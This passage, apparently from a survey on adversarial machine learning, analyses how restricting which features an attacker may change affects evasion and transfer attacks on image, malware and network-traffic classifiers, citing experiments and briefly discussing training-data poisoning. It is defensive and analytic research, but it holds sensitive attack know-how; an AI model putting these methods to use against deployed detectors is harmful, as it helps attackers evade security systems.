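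Let $P$ be the operation that keeps the entries of a vector belonging to mutable features and sets the others to zero. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ who can change only those features does best on the surrogate by stepping along $P\hat g$. The target's loss then rises by about

$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{(P\hat g)^{\top} g}{\lVert P\hat g\rVert_2} = \epsilon \times \lVert Pg\rVert_2 \times \cos(P\hat g,\,Pg).$$

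The two forms are equal because $P\hat g$ is zero on the fixed features, so the target's gradient on those features contributes nothing. This is the unrestricted formula with both gradients limited to the mutable features.

The length $\lVert Pg\rVert_2$ is never greater than $\lVert g\rVert_2$, but the cosine can rise or fall. In the earlier example, the target gradient is (3, 4), the surrogate gradient is (2, 0), the alignment is 0.6 and the budget is 0.1. If the second feature is fixed, the target's gradient shrinks to (3, 0) and the alignment rises to 1. The transfer attack still raises the loss by 0.3 because it never used the second feature, while the white-box rise falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the first feature is fixed instead, the surrogate's gradient becomes zero and gives the attacker no direction, although the target is still sensitive to the second feature.

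Demontis and colleagues fix a feature by setting its lower and upper bounds to its current value. Their algorithm takes a gradient step and then projects the result back onto the allowed set. This order weakens an L2 attack that takes only one step. If the mutable part of the surrogate's gradient is half as long as the whole gradient, an attacker who steps a distance $\epsilon$ along the whole gradient and then restores the fixed features has moved only $\epsilon/2$, half her budget. Repeated steps use the rest of the budget, so a one-step attack can make a restriction look more protective than it is. The problem does not arise under an L-infinity budget, which limits each feature separately.

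### The square-root law

How much the gradient shrinks depends on which directions remain. In the simplest case, they form a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the original $d$ dimensions, and the gradient keeps about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length. This is because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in a random orientation each square averages $1/d$, and the sum of $m$ of them averages $m/d$.

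For a linear classifier with score $f(x)$ and weights $w$, the smallest L2 change that reaches the decision boundary has length $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_2$. Within the subspace it has length $|f(x)|/\lVert Pw\rVert_2$. The ratio of the second to the first is about

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2}{\lVert Pw\rVert_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

With $d = 100$ and $m = 25$, the attacker needs a change twice as large. If she can use only one dimension in a hundred, the change must be ten times as large, which might still be hard to see in an image.

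Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this law and bounded how much the result can vary by chance. For a single linear boundary with $m = 25$ and $d = 100$, their bounds place the factor between 1.4 and 3.4 with probability at least 90%. These bounds are loose, since the exact distribution of the projected length gives a 90% range of about 1.7 to 2.5. The range narrows as $m$ grows.

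They also extended the law to curved boundaries, provided the boundary between each relevant pair of classes is flat enough. This condition becomes stricter as $m/d$ falls, because a restricted attacker must move the input further to cross the boundary, and the boundary must stay nearly flat over that distance.

To check the law, they took 1,000 inputs for each of four image networks, drew a new random subspace for each input, and searched for the smallest successful change with and without the restriction. The table shows the measured ratio divided by $\sqrt{d/m}$, with its standard deviation. A value of 1 means the law held exactly.

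| Network and images | $m/d$ = 1/4 | $m/d$ = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The law fits very well, even for large networks. At one hundredth of the dimensions, it predicts a factor of 10, and the averages correspond to factors between 10.4 and 11. The spread is widest for the digits, where one hundredth of 784 pixels leaves only about eight dimensions. However, these were white-box attacks on one network at a time, so they confirm the loss of strength but did not test transfer. The subspaces were also randomly oriented, so in general every pixel could still change, though only in certain combinations.

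An attacker who can change only a random set of features is closer to the practical case. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derived the effect for a linear classifier under several norms. A random choice of $m$ features keeps, on average, $m/d$ of the sum of squared weights, which gives the square-root law again for an L2 budget. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker moves every feature they can change by $\epsilon$, so the score changes by $\epsilon$ times the sum of those features' absolute weights. That sum falls in proportion to $m/d$, without the square root. Leaving a quarter of the features free therefore reduces the change in score by a factor of 2 under L2 and 4 under L-infinity.

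This result lets us treat a restricted attack as an unrestricted attack with a smaller budget. If an attack can change only a random quarter of the pixels, an L2 budget of 4 is equivalent to an unrestricted budget of 2, and an L-infinity budget of 16/255 is equivalent to 4/255. White-box tests on image classifiers agreed closely with this result. Under the L1 norm, however, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the best attack on a linear model uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so a restriction doesn't weaken the attack as long as that feature can still be changed.

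When an attack is limited to a list of features, the square-root law also requires the weight to be spread over many features. Godfrey and colleagues treat the root of the average squared length as the average length, which is safe when many features matter about equally. If one feature out of 100 carries all the weight, a random quarter of the features includes it one time in four. The attacker needs the same change as before if that feature is included and has no attack otherwise, so she never needs the doubled change that the law predicts. A fraud model with forty columns, three of which dominate, would be closer to this case than an image classifier with thousands of pixels.

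### Restrictions that follow or avoid the gradient

In practice, a protocol or a law, rather than chance, decides which features an attacker can change, and its choice may or may not suit the attacker. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a subspace by how much of the gradient's direction it keeps. They call it viable at level $(\alpha, \delta)$ if, for at least a share $1-\delta$ of the inputs, the gradient's direction keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its length when projected onto the subspace. If the subspace is at right angles to the gradient, $\alpha$ is zero and the attacker makes no first-order progress at any budget.

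At the other extreme, a few dimensions may be enough. The gradients at different inputs often point in similar directions, so the leading directions, found from the covariance matrix of the gradient directions, can capture most of them. Let $s$ be the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues of that matrix, which is at most 1. The researchers prove that the corresponding $k$-dimensional subspace keeps at least $\alpha$ of the length for a share of inputs of at least

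$$1 - \frac{1-s}{1-\alpha^2}, \qquad \text{for any } \alpha < \sqrt{s}.$$

For example, if $s$ is 0.9, at least 87% of inputs keep half or more of the gradient. A random subspace would need a quarter of all dimensions to keep half of the gradient on average, while $k$ could be just a few dimensions.

The proportion of features that an attacker can change is therefore a poor guide to how much a restriction protects one model. An attacker who can change ten features out of a hundred might be nearly as strong as an unrestricted one, or almost powerless. These bounds concern a single classifier. Whether a favourable subspace helps against a second model also depends on that model's gradient.

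### Alignment after a restriction

The inner product of two gradients is a sum over features, so the mutable features contribute some share $a$ of it. Let $\hat r$ and $r$ be the shares that they contribute to the squared lengths of the surrogate's and the target's gradients. As long as the original alignment is not zero,

$$\cos(P\hat g,\,Pg) = \cos(\hat g,\,g) \times \frac{a}{\sqrt{\hat r\, r}}.$$

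Under a random restriction, all three shares average $m/d$. When $m$ is large, the fraction is therefore close to 1 and the alignment stays about the same. A random restriction thus weakens white-box and transfer attacks in the same proportion, and raising the L2 budget by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$ restores both.

Two results on random projections, which statisticians use to compress data into fewer dimensions, support this argument. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, show that a suitably scaled random projection preserves inner products on average. Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024), in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, find the distribution of the cosine itself. If two vectors have a cosine of $\rho$, then after projection to $m$ dimensions their cosine is approximately normal, with mean $\rho$ and standard deviation

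$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the gradients of the ResNet18 and VGG16 pair that Zhang and colleagues studied have an average cosine of 0.141. If an attacker keeps 1,000 random dimensions of two gradients with this cosine, the standard deviation of the restricted cosine is about 0.03, so it barely changes. If she keeps 25, the standard deviation is about 0.20. The cosine would then be negative in nearly a quarter of such restrictions and twice as high as before in others.

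The approximation assumes a fairly large $m$ and Gaussian random projections. If the features were a random subset instead, a few dominant ones would widen the spread. Shi and colleagues also give a bound that does not need the large-$m$ approximation, but it is too weak to help here. Even with about 2,050 dimensions, the 95% version of the bound does not rule out a negative cosine after projection for two vectors whose original cosine is 0.141.

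A restriction lowers alignment systematically only if it removes features on which the models agree, so that $a$ is smaller than $\sqrt{\hat r\, r}$. This could happen if it fixed the most informative features. Separately trained models would probably all learn to use those, and might differ more in how they use the weaker features that remain. This is plausible for some kinds of data, but it doesn't follow from the algebra. A restriction that fixes the features on which two models disagree raises their alignment.

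### Two models with four features

Suppose the surrogate has weights (3, 2, 1, 1) and the target has weights (3, 1, −1, 2). Both models give a certain input a score of 1.5, and each changes its label when the score falls below zero. The attacker may move each mutable feature by 1. Since all the surrogate's weights are positive, she lowers every mutable feature.

When the attacker can change all four features, the surrogate's score falls by 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The target's score falls by 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5, where the third term is negative because lowering the third feature raises the target's score. The table compares these falls with those under two restrictions. The fourth column gives the fall that an attacker with full access to the target could achieve.

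| Free features | Surrogate's fall | Target's fall | Target's fall, white-box | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0.80 |
| First two | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Last two | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |

When the attack can change only the first two features, both models' scores still fall by far more than 1.5, and the example fools both. The attack is weaker than before, but the models are better aligned because they agree about these two features.

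When the attacker can change only the last two features, the surrogate's score falls by 2 and the target's by only 1, so the example fools the surrogate but not the target. A white-box attacker could still fool the target under this restriction by raising the third feature and lowering the fourth, which would cut its score by 3. The alignment falls so far because the last two features account for one twelfth of the inner product between the weight vectors, but for 2/15 of the surrogate's squared length and a third of the target's.

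Two of the four features can be left free in six ways, and averaging over these pairs shows the effect of a random restriction. On average, the inner product and both squared lengths are exactly half their original values. The average alignment is 0.69, a little below the original 0.80, but it ranges from 0.32 to 0.96. All six pairs fool the surrogate, but only four fool the target. In this example, a random restriction therefore lowers the conditional transfer rate from 100% to 67% with only a small change in average alignment. This is partly because alignment varies between pairs. The restricted attacks are also weaker, so poor alignment is more likely to make them fail on the target.

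### The distance beyond the surrogate's boundary

Suppose that, within the mutable features, the surrogate's boundary is at a distance $\hat D$ from the input and the target's is at a distance $D$, each measured in its own best direction. The attacker moves a distance $r$ along the surrogate's projected gradient. For linear models, she crosses the surrogate's boundary once $r$ exceeds $\hat D$, but crosses the target's only once

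$$r \times \cos(P\hat g,\,Pg) > D.$$

If the surrogate's and target's decision boundaries are equally far away, an example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary fools the target only if the two models' gradients align perfectly. With an alignment of 0.8, the attacker has to move the example 1.25 times as far as is needed to fool the surrogate, and with an alignment of 0.32, more than three times as far. This is why attacks that use their whole budget transfer better.

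A restriction takes away this extra distance because both boundaries move further away while the budget stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues report average boundary distances of 1.64 for the surrogate, 1.96 for the ordinary target and 2.27 for the adversarially trained target, with a budget of 5. If all three distances grew with $\sqrt{d/m}$, an attacker would need at least 11% of the dimensions to reach the surrogate's boundary, 15% to reach the ordinary target's and 21% to reach the adversarially trained target's. Between 11% and 15%, a typical attack would fool the surrogate but neither target. These percentages are only illustrative because they are extrapolated from averages for one set of digit networks and assume unchanged alignment.

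The conditional transfer rate does not have to keep falling as the restriction tightens, because the attacker also stops fooling the surrogate on the inputs that are hardest to attack, and those inputs drop out of the calculation. Suppose each input is equally far from both models' boundaries, these distances are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the alignment is always 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 4 then gets the following results under random restrictions.

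| Share of dimensions free | Surrogate success rate | Conditional transfer rate | End-to-end evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 1/16 | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The first restriction halves the attacker's reach, from 4 to 2 on the surrogate and from 3.2 to 1.6 on the target. She can still fool the surrogate on every input, but she can no longer fool the target on every input, so the surrogate success rate doesn't change and conditional transfer falls to 80%. The second restriction halves her reach again, which halves the surrogate success rate and leaves conditional transfer at 80%.

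If the distances from the inputs to the boundaries were instead spread evenly from 1 to 2, the conditional transfer rate would fall from 60% with a quarter of the dimensions free to about 5% with a tenth. So with the same two models and the same kind of restriction, the transfer rate can hold steady or collapse, depending on how many inputs lie close to a boundary.

### Whole steps and one-way changes

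A binary feature can only change by 1, so an L2 budget of 0.9 allows no change to such features. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and may poorly predict the effect of a full step. Rounding can also undo an attack. If an algorithm moves each of a hundred binary features by 0.4, rounding them to 0 or 1 restores the original input.

Tramèr and colleagues met this problem with Android malware. They rounded the altered features to 0 or 1 when they counted adversarial directions, but not when they measured the distances between decision boundaries, because rounding would have made the measurements too coarse. They therefore measured the malware distances through points that do not correspond to any app.

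Many discrete features can also move in only one direction. A binary feature at 0 can only rise, and an attacker who may add code but not delete it can never switch a feature off. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the allowed directions, about half of the mutable features are useless to the attacker, which reduces the attack's strength by a further factor of about $\sqrt 2$ under an L2 budget. The useful half differs from model to model. A transfer attacker chooses features using the surrogate's gradient, and changing some of them may help the target classify the input correctly.

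Coarse steps can nevertheless help transfer, because they prevent an attacker from stopping just past the boundary. In the four-feature example, an attacker who wants the smallest change and can use fractions would lower the first feature by slightly more than 0.5, and both scores would end up barely below zero. If she has to move in whole units, she lowers it by 1. Both scores then fall by 3, twice what is needed, so the attack could still transfer if the models disagreed by a fairly large amount.

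### Equality rules

A linear equality rule requires some weighted sum of the features to stay constant. If the rule's coefficients form the vector $c$, a change $\delta$ is legal only when $c^{\top}\delta = 0$, and the attacker has to remove the part of the gradient that points along $c$:

$$P\hat g = \hat g - \frac{c^{\top}\hat g}{\lVert c\rVert_2^2}\,c.$$

Each such rule removes one dimension. Five randomly oriented rules on 100 features would increase the smallest successful change by less than 3%. But a rule may remove the direction that matters most. Suppose the total of the four features in the example must stay fixed. The surrogate's weights are all positive, so most of its gradient lies in the direction that changes the total. The gradient's squared length drops from 15 to 2.75, whereas losing a random dimension would leave 11.25 on average. The squared length of the target's gradient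 drops only to 8.75, and the alignment between the two gradients falls from 0.80 to 0.66.

Fixed features and equality rules together can be more restrictive than either alone. If only the last two features are free and their total must stay the same, the attacker can only raise one and lower the other by the same amount. The surrogate gives both a weight of 1, so its score does not change. The target's score would fall by 3 if she raised the third feature and lowered the fourth, but she could not learn this from the surrogate. When a restriction leaves only one direction, the alignment is 1 or −1, or undefined if one of the gradients is zero.

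Rules can also freeze features listed as mutable. Under the loan formula, an applicant who cannot change the interest rate or the instalment can change the amount only together with the term, so these two mutable features provide only one degree of freedom. The formula is also nonlinear, so a straight step along the projected gradient soon leaves the set of valid applications. Correcting the result afterwards can undo the attack, as it did in Simonetto and colleagues' botnet experiment.

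However, an equality rule can improve transfer. Suppose two features add up to 10 in every training record. Subtracting 3 from a linear model's weights on both features and adding 30 to its constant term does not change its score on any valid record. The training data therefore cannot determine this part of the weights, and two models may differ in it by chance, although a penalty on large weights reduces the difference.

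For example, a surrogate with weights (3, 2) and a target with weights (0, −1) can agree on the score of every valid record. An attacker who ignores the rule and lowers both features by 1 reduces the surrogate's score by 5 but raises the target's by 1. An attacker who obeys the rule, lowering the first feature by 1 and raising the second by 1, reduces both scores by 1. The legal attack is five times weaker on the surrogate, but it transfers fully to the target because the rule excludes the only direction in which the two models disagree.

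## Image experiments in which only part of the input may change

In image experiments, the experimenter can add or remove a restriction of her choice, such as a ban on changing the border of each picture, while keeping the pictures and trained models the same. Unlike network records and loan applications, images have no rules of their own, so $v$ stays at 1 as long as the attack obeys the experimenter's restriction. Any fall in evasion therefore has to come from $s$ or $t$.

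### Attacks on the middle of a digit

Suciu and colleagues ran such a test on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They attacked a convolutional network that classified 98.95% of validation images correctly, using the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). At each step, this targeted attack changes the pair of pixels that most moves the model towards the attacker's chosen wrong label, and it stops once the model gives that label. They made 100 attempts in each of eleven settings.

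The experiments limited the attacker's control by fixing a border of the image, as if the owner had put a watermark there. The attacker could change only a central square 12, 18 or 22 pixels wide, which is 18%, 41% or 62% of the image. The other settings limited what the attacker knew.

| Attacker's situation | Success on her own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and control | 80% | 80% |
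| Can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |
| Can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Knows 62% of the pixels | 86% | 7% |
| Knows 33% of the pixels | 67% | 3% |
| Surrogate with narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| Surrogate with one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Has 70% of the target's training images | 93% | 18% |
| Has 80% of them, plus new images | 90% | 18% |

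The fall from 80% to 4% probably occurred because the researchers let JSMA change any pixel and then undid its changes to the border, though the paper describes it as a drop in transferability. The attack had no chance to look for other pixels inside the permitted square. The figure for the attacker's own model stayed at 80% because it was measured on the images before the border changes were undone.

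The paper names no separate model or training set for these attackers, and they appear to have used the target itself. Their 80% success rate matches the white-box result, as does their mean perturbation size of 0.026 when 62% of the image could be changed. No attacker with a different model got above 20%, so 80% would be surprising for an attacker using one. If the surrogate and target were the same network, no transfer between models took place, and 34% and 4% are white-box success rates for trimmed examples. Those rates would show the effect of losing control over part of the image, but not whether two models disagree.

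These experiments also understate what a restricted attacker could do. When 41% of the image could change, the mean perturbation was 0.022, so trimming kept about 85% of the change, yet more than half of the attacks that had succeeded now failed. When an attack stops at the decision boundary, undoing a small part of it is often enough to restore the correct label. An attacker who knew about the border could choose other pixels and would do at least as well, since she could also use the trimmed images.

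Limiting JSMA to 62% of the pixels in MNIST images did not weaken the attack, because the digits sit in the middle of the frame and JSMA seems to have made little use of the blank margin around them.

### The same square, unknown instead of unchangeable

One attacker could change only the central square of 22 by 22 pixels, and succeeded 80% of the time. Another knew only that square, so she had to train her surrogate on cropped digits, and succeeded 7% of the time. The comparison clearly separates the effect of not knowing the outer pixels from the effect of being unable to change them. (The paper gives 32% and 62% as the shares of features that cropping removed, but these must be the shares that remained, because removing a border 6 or 3 pixels wide leaves 33% or 62% of a 28-by-28 image. Success was below 10% on either reading.)

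The success rates on the target count every attempt, including any that failed on the surrogate, so dividing them by the surrogate success rate gives an upper bound on conditional transfer. This bound is 8% for the attacker who knew 62% of the pixels, 24% for the narrower surrogate, 10% for the shallower one, and about 20% for the attackers with different training images. Conditional transfer was therefore poor even though all these attackers could change every pixel they knew about.

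The choice of attack probably explains much of this, since JSMA stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate. Earlier work had reported success above 80% with JSMA, which Suciu and colleagues attribute to a way of generating training data that made the surrogate a closer copy of the target. Both explanations could be true. With 100 attempts per setting, the difference between 3% and 7% could easily be chance, and the one between 10% and 20% is borderline, but all four rates are clearly below 80%.

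### Smooth changes only

Another kind of restriction limits the pattern of the change rather than which pixels may change. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, represents an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image, as in a gradual shift from light to dark, while high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next. An attacker limited to low frequencies can alter the whole image, but neighbouring pixels must change by similar amounts.

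This restriction hinders a white-box attacker surprisingly little. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) ran a strong white-box attack in progressively smaller low-frequency subspaces of images with 150,528 values.

| Dimensions available | Success rate | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 2,352 (1/64) | 100% | 0.000069 |
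| 588 (1/256) | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 147 (1/1,024) | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

When the perturbation was restricted to low frequencies making up one in 64 dimensions, its squared length grew by a factor of 2.5, so it was about 1.6 times as long. In a randomly oriented subspace of that size, the square-root law would require a perturbation 8 times as long. The low frequencies evidently contain far more of the gradient than a random subspace would. Consistent with this, random low-frequency noise fooled a ResNet-50 more often than ordinary noise of the same size. Guo and colleagues also attacked models without knowing their internals, but they queried the target repeatedly, so their results do not concern transfer.

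Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested transfer in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. Reports had suggested that low-frequency attacks transfer better, but searching any smaller space might have had the same benefit. To control for this, they compared four masks that kept equal numbers of frequencies: the lowest, the highest, the middle ones and a random selection. One setting kept 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 frequencies, about 18%. The targets were an undefended ImageNet network, an adversarially trained one, and the adversarially trained network combined with each of the four best defences from a 2017 competition.

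The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks in every setting, so the smaller search space does not explain its advantage. Untargeted attacks on the defended models transferred much better with this mask than without any restriction. The mask did not improve transfer between undefended models, and targeted attacks on defended models failed to transfer with or without it.

Restricting an attack creates no new adversarial examples, but it can exclude directions that work only on the surrogate, as the equality rule does for two linear models. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the defences had removed weaknesses mainly at higher frequencies. The unrestricted attack used its perturbation budget at those frequencies, while the low-frequency attack used it where the defended models were still about as weak as undefended ones. Undefended models also share weaknesses at other frequencies, so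 restricting the attack to low frequencies doesn't help against them.

If this explanation is right, the benefit is specific to a certain generation of defences, and a model trained against smooth perturbations might not show it. The comparison also favours the low-frequency attack, because both attackers could change each pixel by up to 16/255 even though people could see only the low-frequency changes. A limit on visibility would have given the low-frequency attacker a smaller budget.

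On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the restriction only made results worse. The target was an adversarially trained network with a 12.9% error rate on ordinary images.

| Frequencies kept | White-box attack | Transfer from a defended surrogate | Transfer from an undefended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
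| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

These figures allow a rough separation of strength from transfer. Suppose they include the 12.9% of images that the network gets wrong anyway. Without a restriction, the white-box attack then added 41.7 percentage points of error and the attack from the defended surrogate added 25.2, or 60% as much. With 4 by 4 frequencies, the two attacks added 13.6 and 7.1 points, and the ratio was 52%. The restriction took away about two thirds of the white-box attack's effect and slightly more of the transfer attack's. Nearly all of the damage was to strength. (The undefended surrogate was useless from the start, so its column cannot show an effect.)

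### Newer attacks that use frequency

Later papers disagree on which frequencies an attacker should use. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) credits early studies with showing that limiting an attack to low frequencies is enough to improve black-box transfer. This claim is broader than the 2019 experiments support, because they found no such benefit for undefended models.

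Some recent attacks favour smooth changes. *IDATA* (2026) perturbs only the low-frequency part of an intermediate representation inside a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The paper reports that this transfers better than perturbing the whole representation and leaves less visible artefacts. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also searches inside an image generator. Its perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies even without a mask, because of how the generator's decoder builds images.

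*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) argues that high frequencies may matter more for effective perturbations, and *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) objects to the field's focus on low frequencies. Both papers use high frequencies to work out what to attack, but the final perturbation can still be smooth, so they disagree with the low-frequency work less than they seem to.

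*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gain. It replaces the usual limit on each pixel with a weighted limit on overlapping wave patterns, each with its own position, frequency and orientation. On undefended ImageNet models, the resulting examples fooled models other than the surrogate 74.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring white-box robustness, and 32.8% for an attack based on ordinary frequencies. On defended models, the new attack reached 63.4% and AutoAttack 30.9%. The new attack and AutoAttack fooled their own surrogates almost equally often, so the gain is in transfer.

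However, this attacker's budget has a different shape, and it may not restrict her in any useful sense. She can still change every pixel. Kouni and colleagues gave the two sets of allowed perturbations the same volume to make the comparison fair, but sets of equal volume can allow perturbations of different maximum sizes. A circle of radius 1 has the same area as an ellipse with semi-axes of 4 and 1/4, and an attacker whose best direction lies along the ellipse's long axis can go four times as far. AutoAttack is also a weak baseline here because it was not designed for transfer. The experiment makes a good case that the shape of the budget matters, but it does not separate the effect of the shape from that of the extra distance it may allow.

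### A tenth of the pixels

A sparse attack may change only a small share of the pixels, anywhere in the image. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) compared such attacks on ImageNet, with about 10% of the pixels changed and each value changed by at most 10/255. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the targets were five other convolutional networks and five vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles.

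Some attacks use the surrogate's gradient to optimize a perturbation for each image separately. Others train a second network, called a generator, on many images to produce perturbations that fool the surrogate. The table shows two attacks of each kind. GPG is an existing generator, and the last row adds the paper's own method for controlling how many pixels the generator changes.

| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
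|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ (gradient) | 100% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| sPGD, unprojected (gradient) | 99.95% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| GPG (generator) | 80.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% |
| GPG with density control | 83.1% | 42.1% | 13.5% |

The attacks that did best on the surrogate did worst on the targets. Conditional transfer to the convolutional networks was at most about 20% for the gradient attacks, but could have been as high as 50% for the last generator. A generator has to find changes that work on many pictures, which probably keeps it from exploiting the surrogate's quirks on any one of them. The 10% limit alone therefore doesn't explain the gradient attacks' low transfer, since the choice of algorithm can make a twofold difference under the same limit.

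The table has no attack that changes every pixel, so we cannot use it to measure how much the limit itself reduces transfer. The training records, which come from a single run, give some idea. In them, the choice of pixels mattered more than the number changed. When the researchers raised the penalty that makes GPG change fewer pixels, the share it changed fell from between 15% and 18% towards 10%, and its average success on the ten targets fell from 24.6% to 19.9%. But with their density control, the same generator reached 27.1% while changing 9.9% of the pixels, when the ordinary version was at 23.2% with 15.3%.

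The results also depend on how strictly the experimenter enforces the limit. The generators kept to 10% only on average, and more than 60% of GPG's perturbations were over the limit. When Song and Jung counted every image over 10% as a failure, GPG's average success across all ten targets was 7.95%, below the 12.8% of PGD₀, which stays within the limit on each image. In the earlier notation, the stricter rule reduced $v$, and the ranking of the attacks reversed although the models and perturbations were the same. With density control, GPG reached 13.7% under the strict rule.

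The EGS-TSSA generator may change only the parts of an image that are important to the surrogate. It extends an older generator, TSAA, so comparing the two shows the effect of restricting where changes can be made. Without density control, the restriction raised success on the convolutional targets from 25.2% to 29.2%, but with density control it lowered success from 40.8% to 29.5%. Under the strict count, most of the restriction's apparent benefit came from keeping more images within the limit. When density control already did this, the restriction only removed useful pixels. A map of what is important to one model may be a poor guide to where other models are weak.

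Patch attacks confine the attacker to a single region, such as a sticker on a road sign, but usually let her change the pixels there by any amount. The results for EGS-TSSA apply only loosely to patch attacks, because its changes are faint and its regions depend on the surrogate model. The digit experiment confines changes to a single square, as a patch attack does, but its attack didn't take the square into account. A patch attacker designs the pattern for the available region and can compensate for a small area with large changes, which neither experiment allowed.

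### Taking control away from the attacker

If attacks weaken when attackers control less of the input, a defender might try to limit that control. Suciu and colleagues propose extracting features from "uncorrelated sources", so that someone who can manipulate one source cannot manipulate the others. For example, a malware detector could combine an app's contents with reports about its behaviour from other people's devices.

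Their evidence for this comes mostly from poisoning, in which the attacker plants doctored examples in the training data so that the model misclassifies one chosen input. Against an Android malware detector, an attacker with full control succeeded in 50% of cases. Success fell to 32% when the attacker could alter only the features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. Those features make up about 40% of the total. Unlike in the digit attack, the attacker here kept to the limit while building the examples, so the drop is more believable. Against a system that predicts data breaches partly from blacklists of suspicious addresses, success was 63% when the attacker could influence many of the blacklist features and 5% when the attacker could influence few.

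Poisoning an image classifier gave a different result. Attackers who could change between a quarter and three quarters of the image succeeded 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 70% for those who could change all of it. The researchers think the smaller changes made the planted images less conspicuous. The differences are small, but they give no sign that restricting attackers protected the classifier. The digit experiment is the only test of evasion, and the mildest restriction gave no protection there either.

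The proposal seems sound in principle, but it needs one source that the attacker cannot change, either directly or as a side effect of changing the other, rather than two "uncorrelated" sources. Two sources that both help to identify malware will be correlated across apps, because both depend on whether the app is malicious.

It is hard to guarantee that attackers cannot change a feature, because they can often influence it indirectly. Only a blacklist's operator can edit it, but an attacker who breaks into a company's servers and sends spam from them can get the company listed. A system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit may count tweets about each flaw, and anyone can post tweets. In both cases, the defender might have classed the feature as safe because it comes from a third party.

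The model also has to rely on the protected features. Suppose a detector adds up points and blocks any app with a positive score. A malicious app scores 3 on features its author controls, and she can lower that score by 4, so the app gets through. If the defender adds a reputation score from an outside source that contributes 2 points, the same changes leave the app at 1, and the detector blocks it. But if the author publishes under a new name with no history, the reputation score may contribute nothing, and the app gets through as before. The defender could give reputation more weight and treat a missing history as suspicious, but this would also block honest newcomers.

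An adaptive attacker would search only among the features she still controls and make the largest changes she could without being caught. The digit experiment did not include such an attacker, so its 4% should not reassure a defender. The attacker would also prefer changes that work against several surrogate models, since some restricted attacks transfer far better than others. To measure how much protecting certain features helps, a defender should give the attacker full access to the model, tell her which features she cannot change, and record how often she still succeeds.

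## Network traffic, where feature values must fit together

In the image experiments, an attacker could change one pixel without affecting the others. Traffic features depend on each other because a program computes many of them from the same packets. Altering one packet changes several features, and altering one feature alone often gives a record that no set of packets could produce.

### How packets become a record

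A flow is a series of packets between two endpoints, such as the packets that carry one download. A program called a flow exporter groups packets into flows and computes totals, averages and other statistics for each flow. Other software then converts categories into yes-or-no columns, rescales the numbers and passes the result to the classifier.

In a hypothetical flow of five packets, the client sends packets of 60, 500 and 60 bytes, and the server replies with packets of 60 and 1,000 bytes. An attacker who controls the client then adds 100 bytes of padding to the client's last packet.

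| Feature | Original | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 620 | 720 |
| Bytes received | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| Total bytes | 1,680 | 1,780 |
| Mean packet length | 336 | 356 |
| Longest packet | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of packet length | 373 | 360 |

The padding changes four of the six features. It lowers the standard deviation of packet length because it brings the padded packet closer to the average. If fooling the detector requires both more bytes and a higher standard deviation, this padding won't fool it. An attack that edits the record directly could raise both numbers.

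Researchers turn such dependencies into rules they can check. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Espindola, Santin and colleagues, 2026) defines eight for a detector with 49 features. Three compare two fields that record the same byte count, once for the whole flow and once for each direction. Three more require the mean packet length to lie between the shortest and the longest, for the whole flow and for each direction. The other two require the variance to equal the square of the standard deviation, and every statistic about returning packets to be zero if no packets came back.

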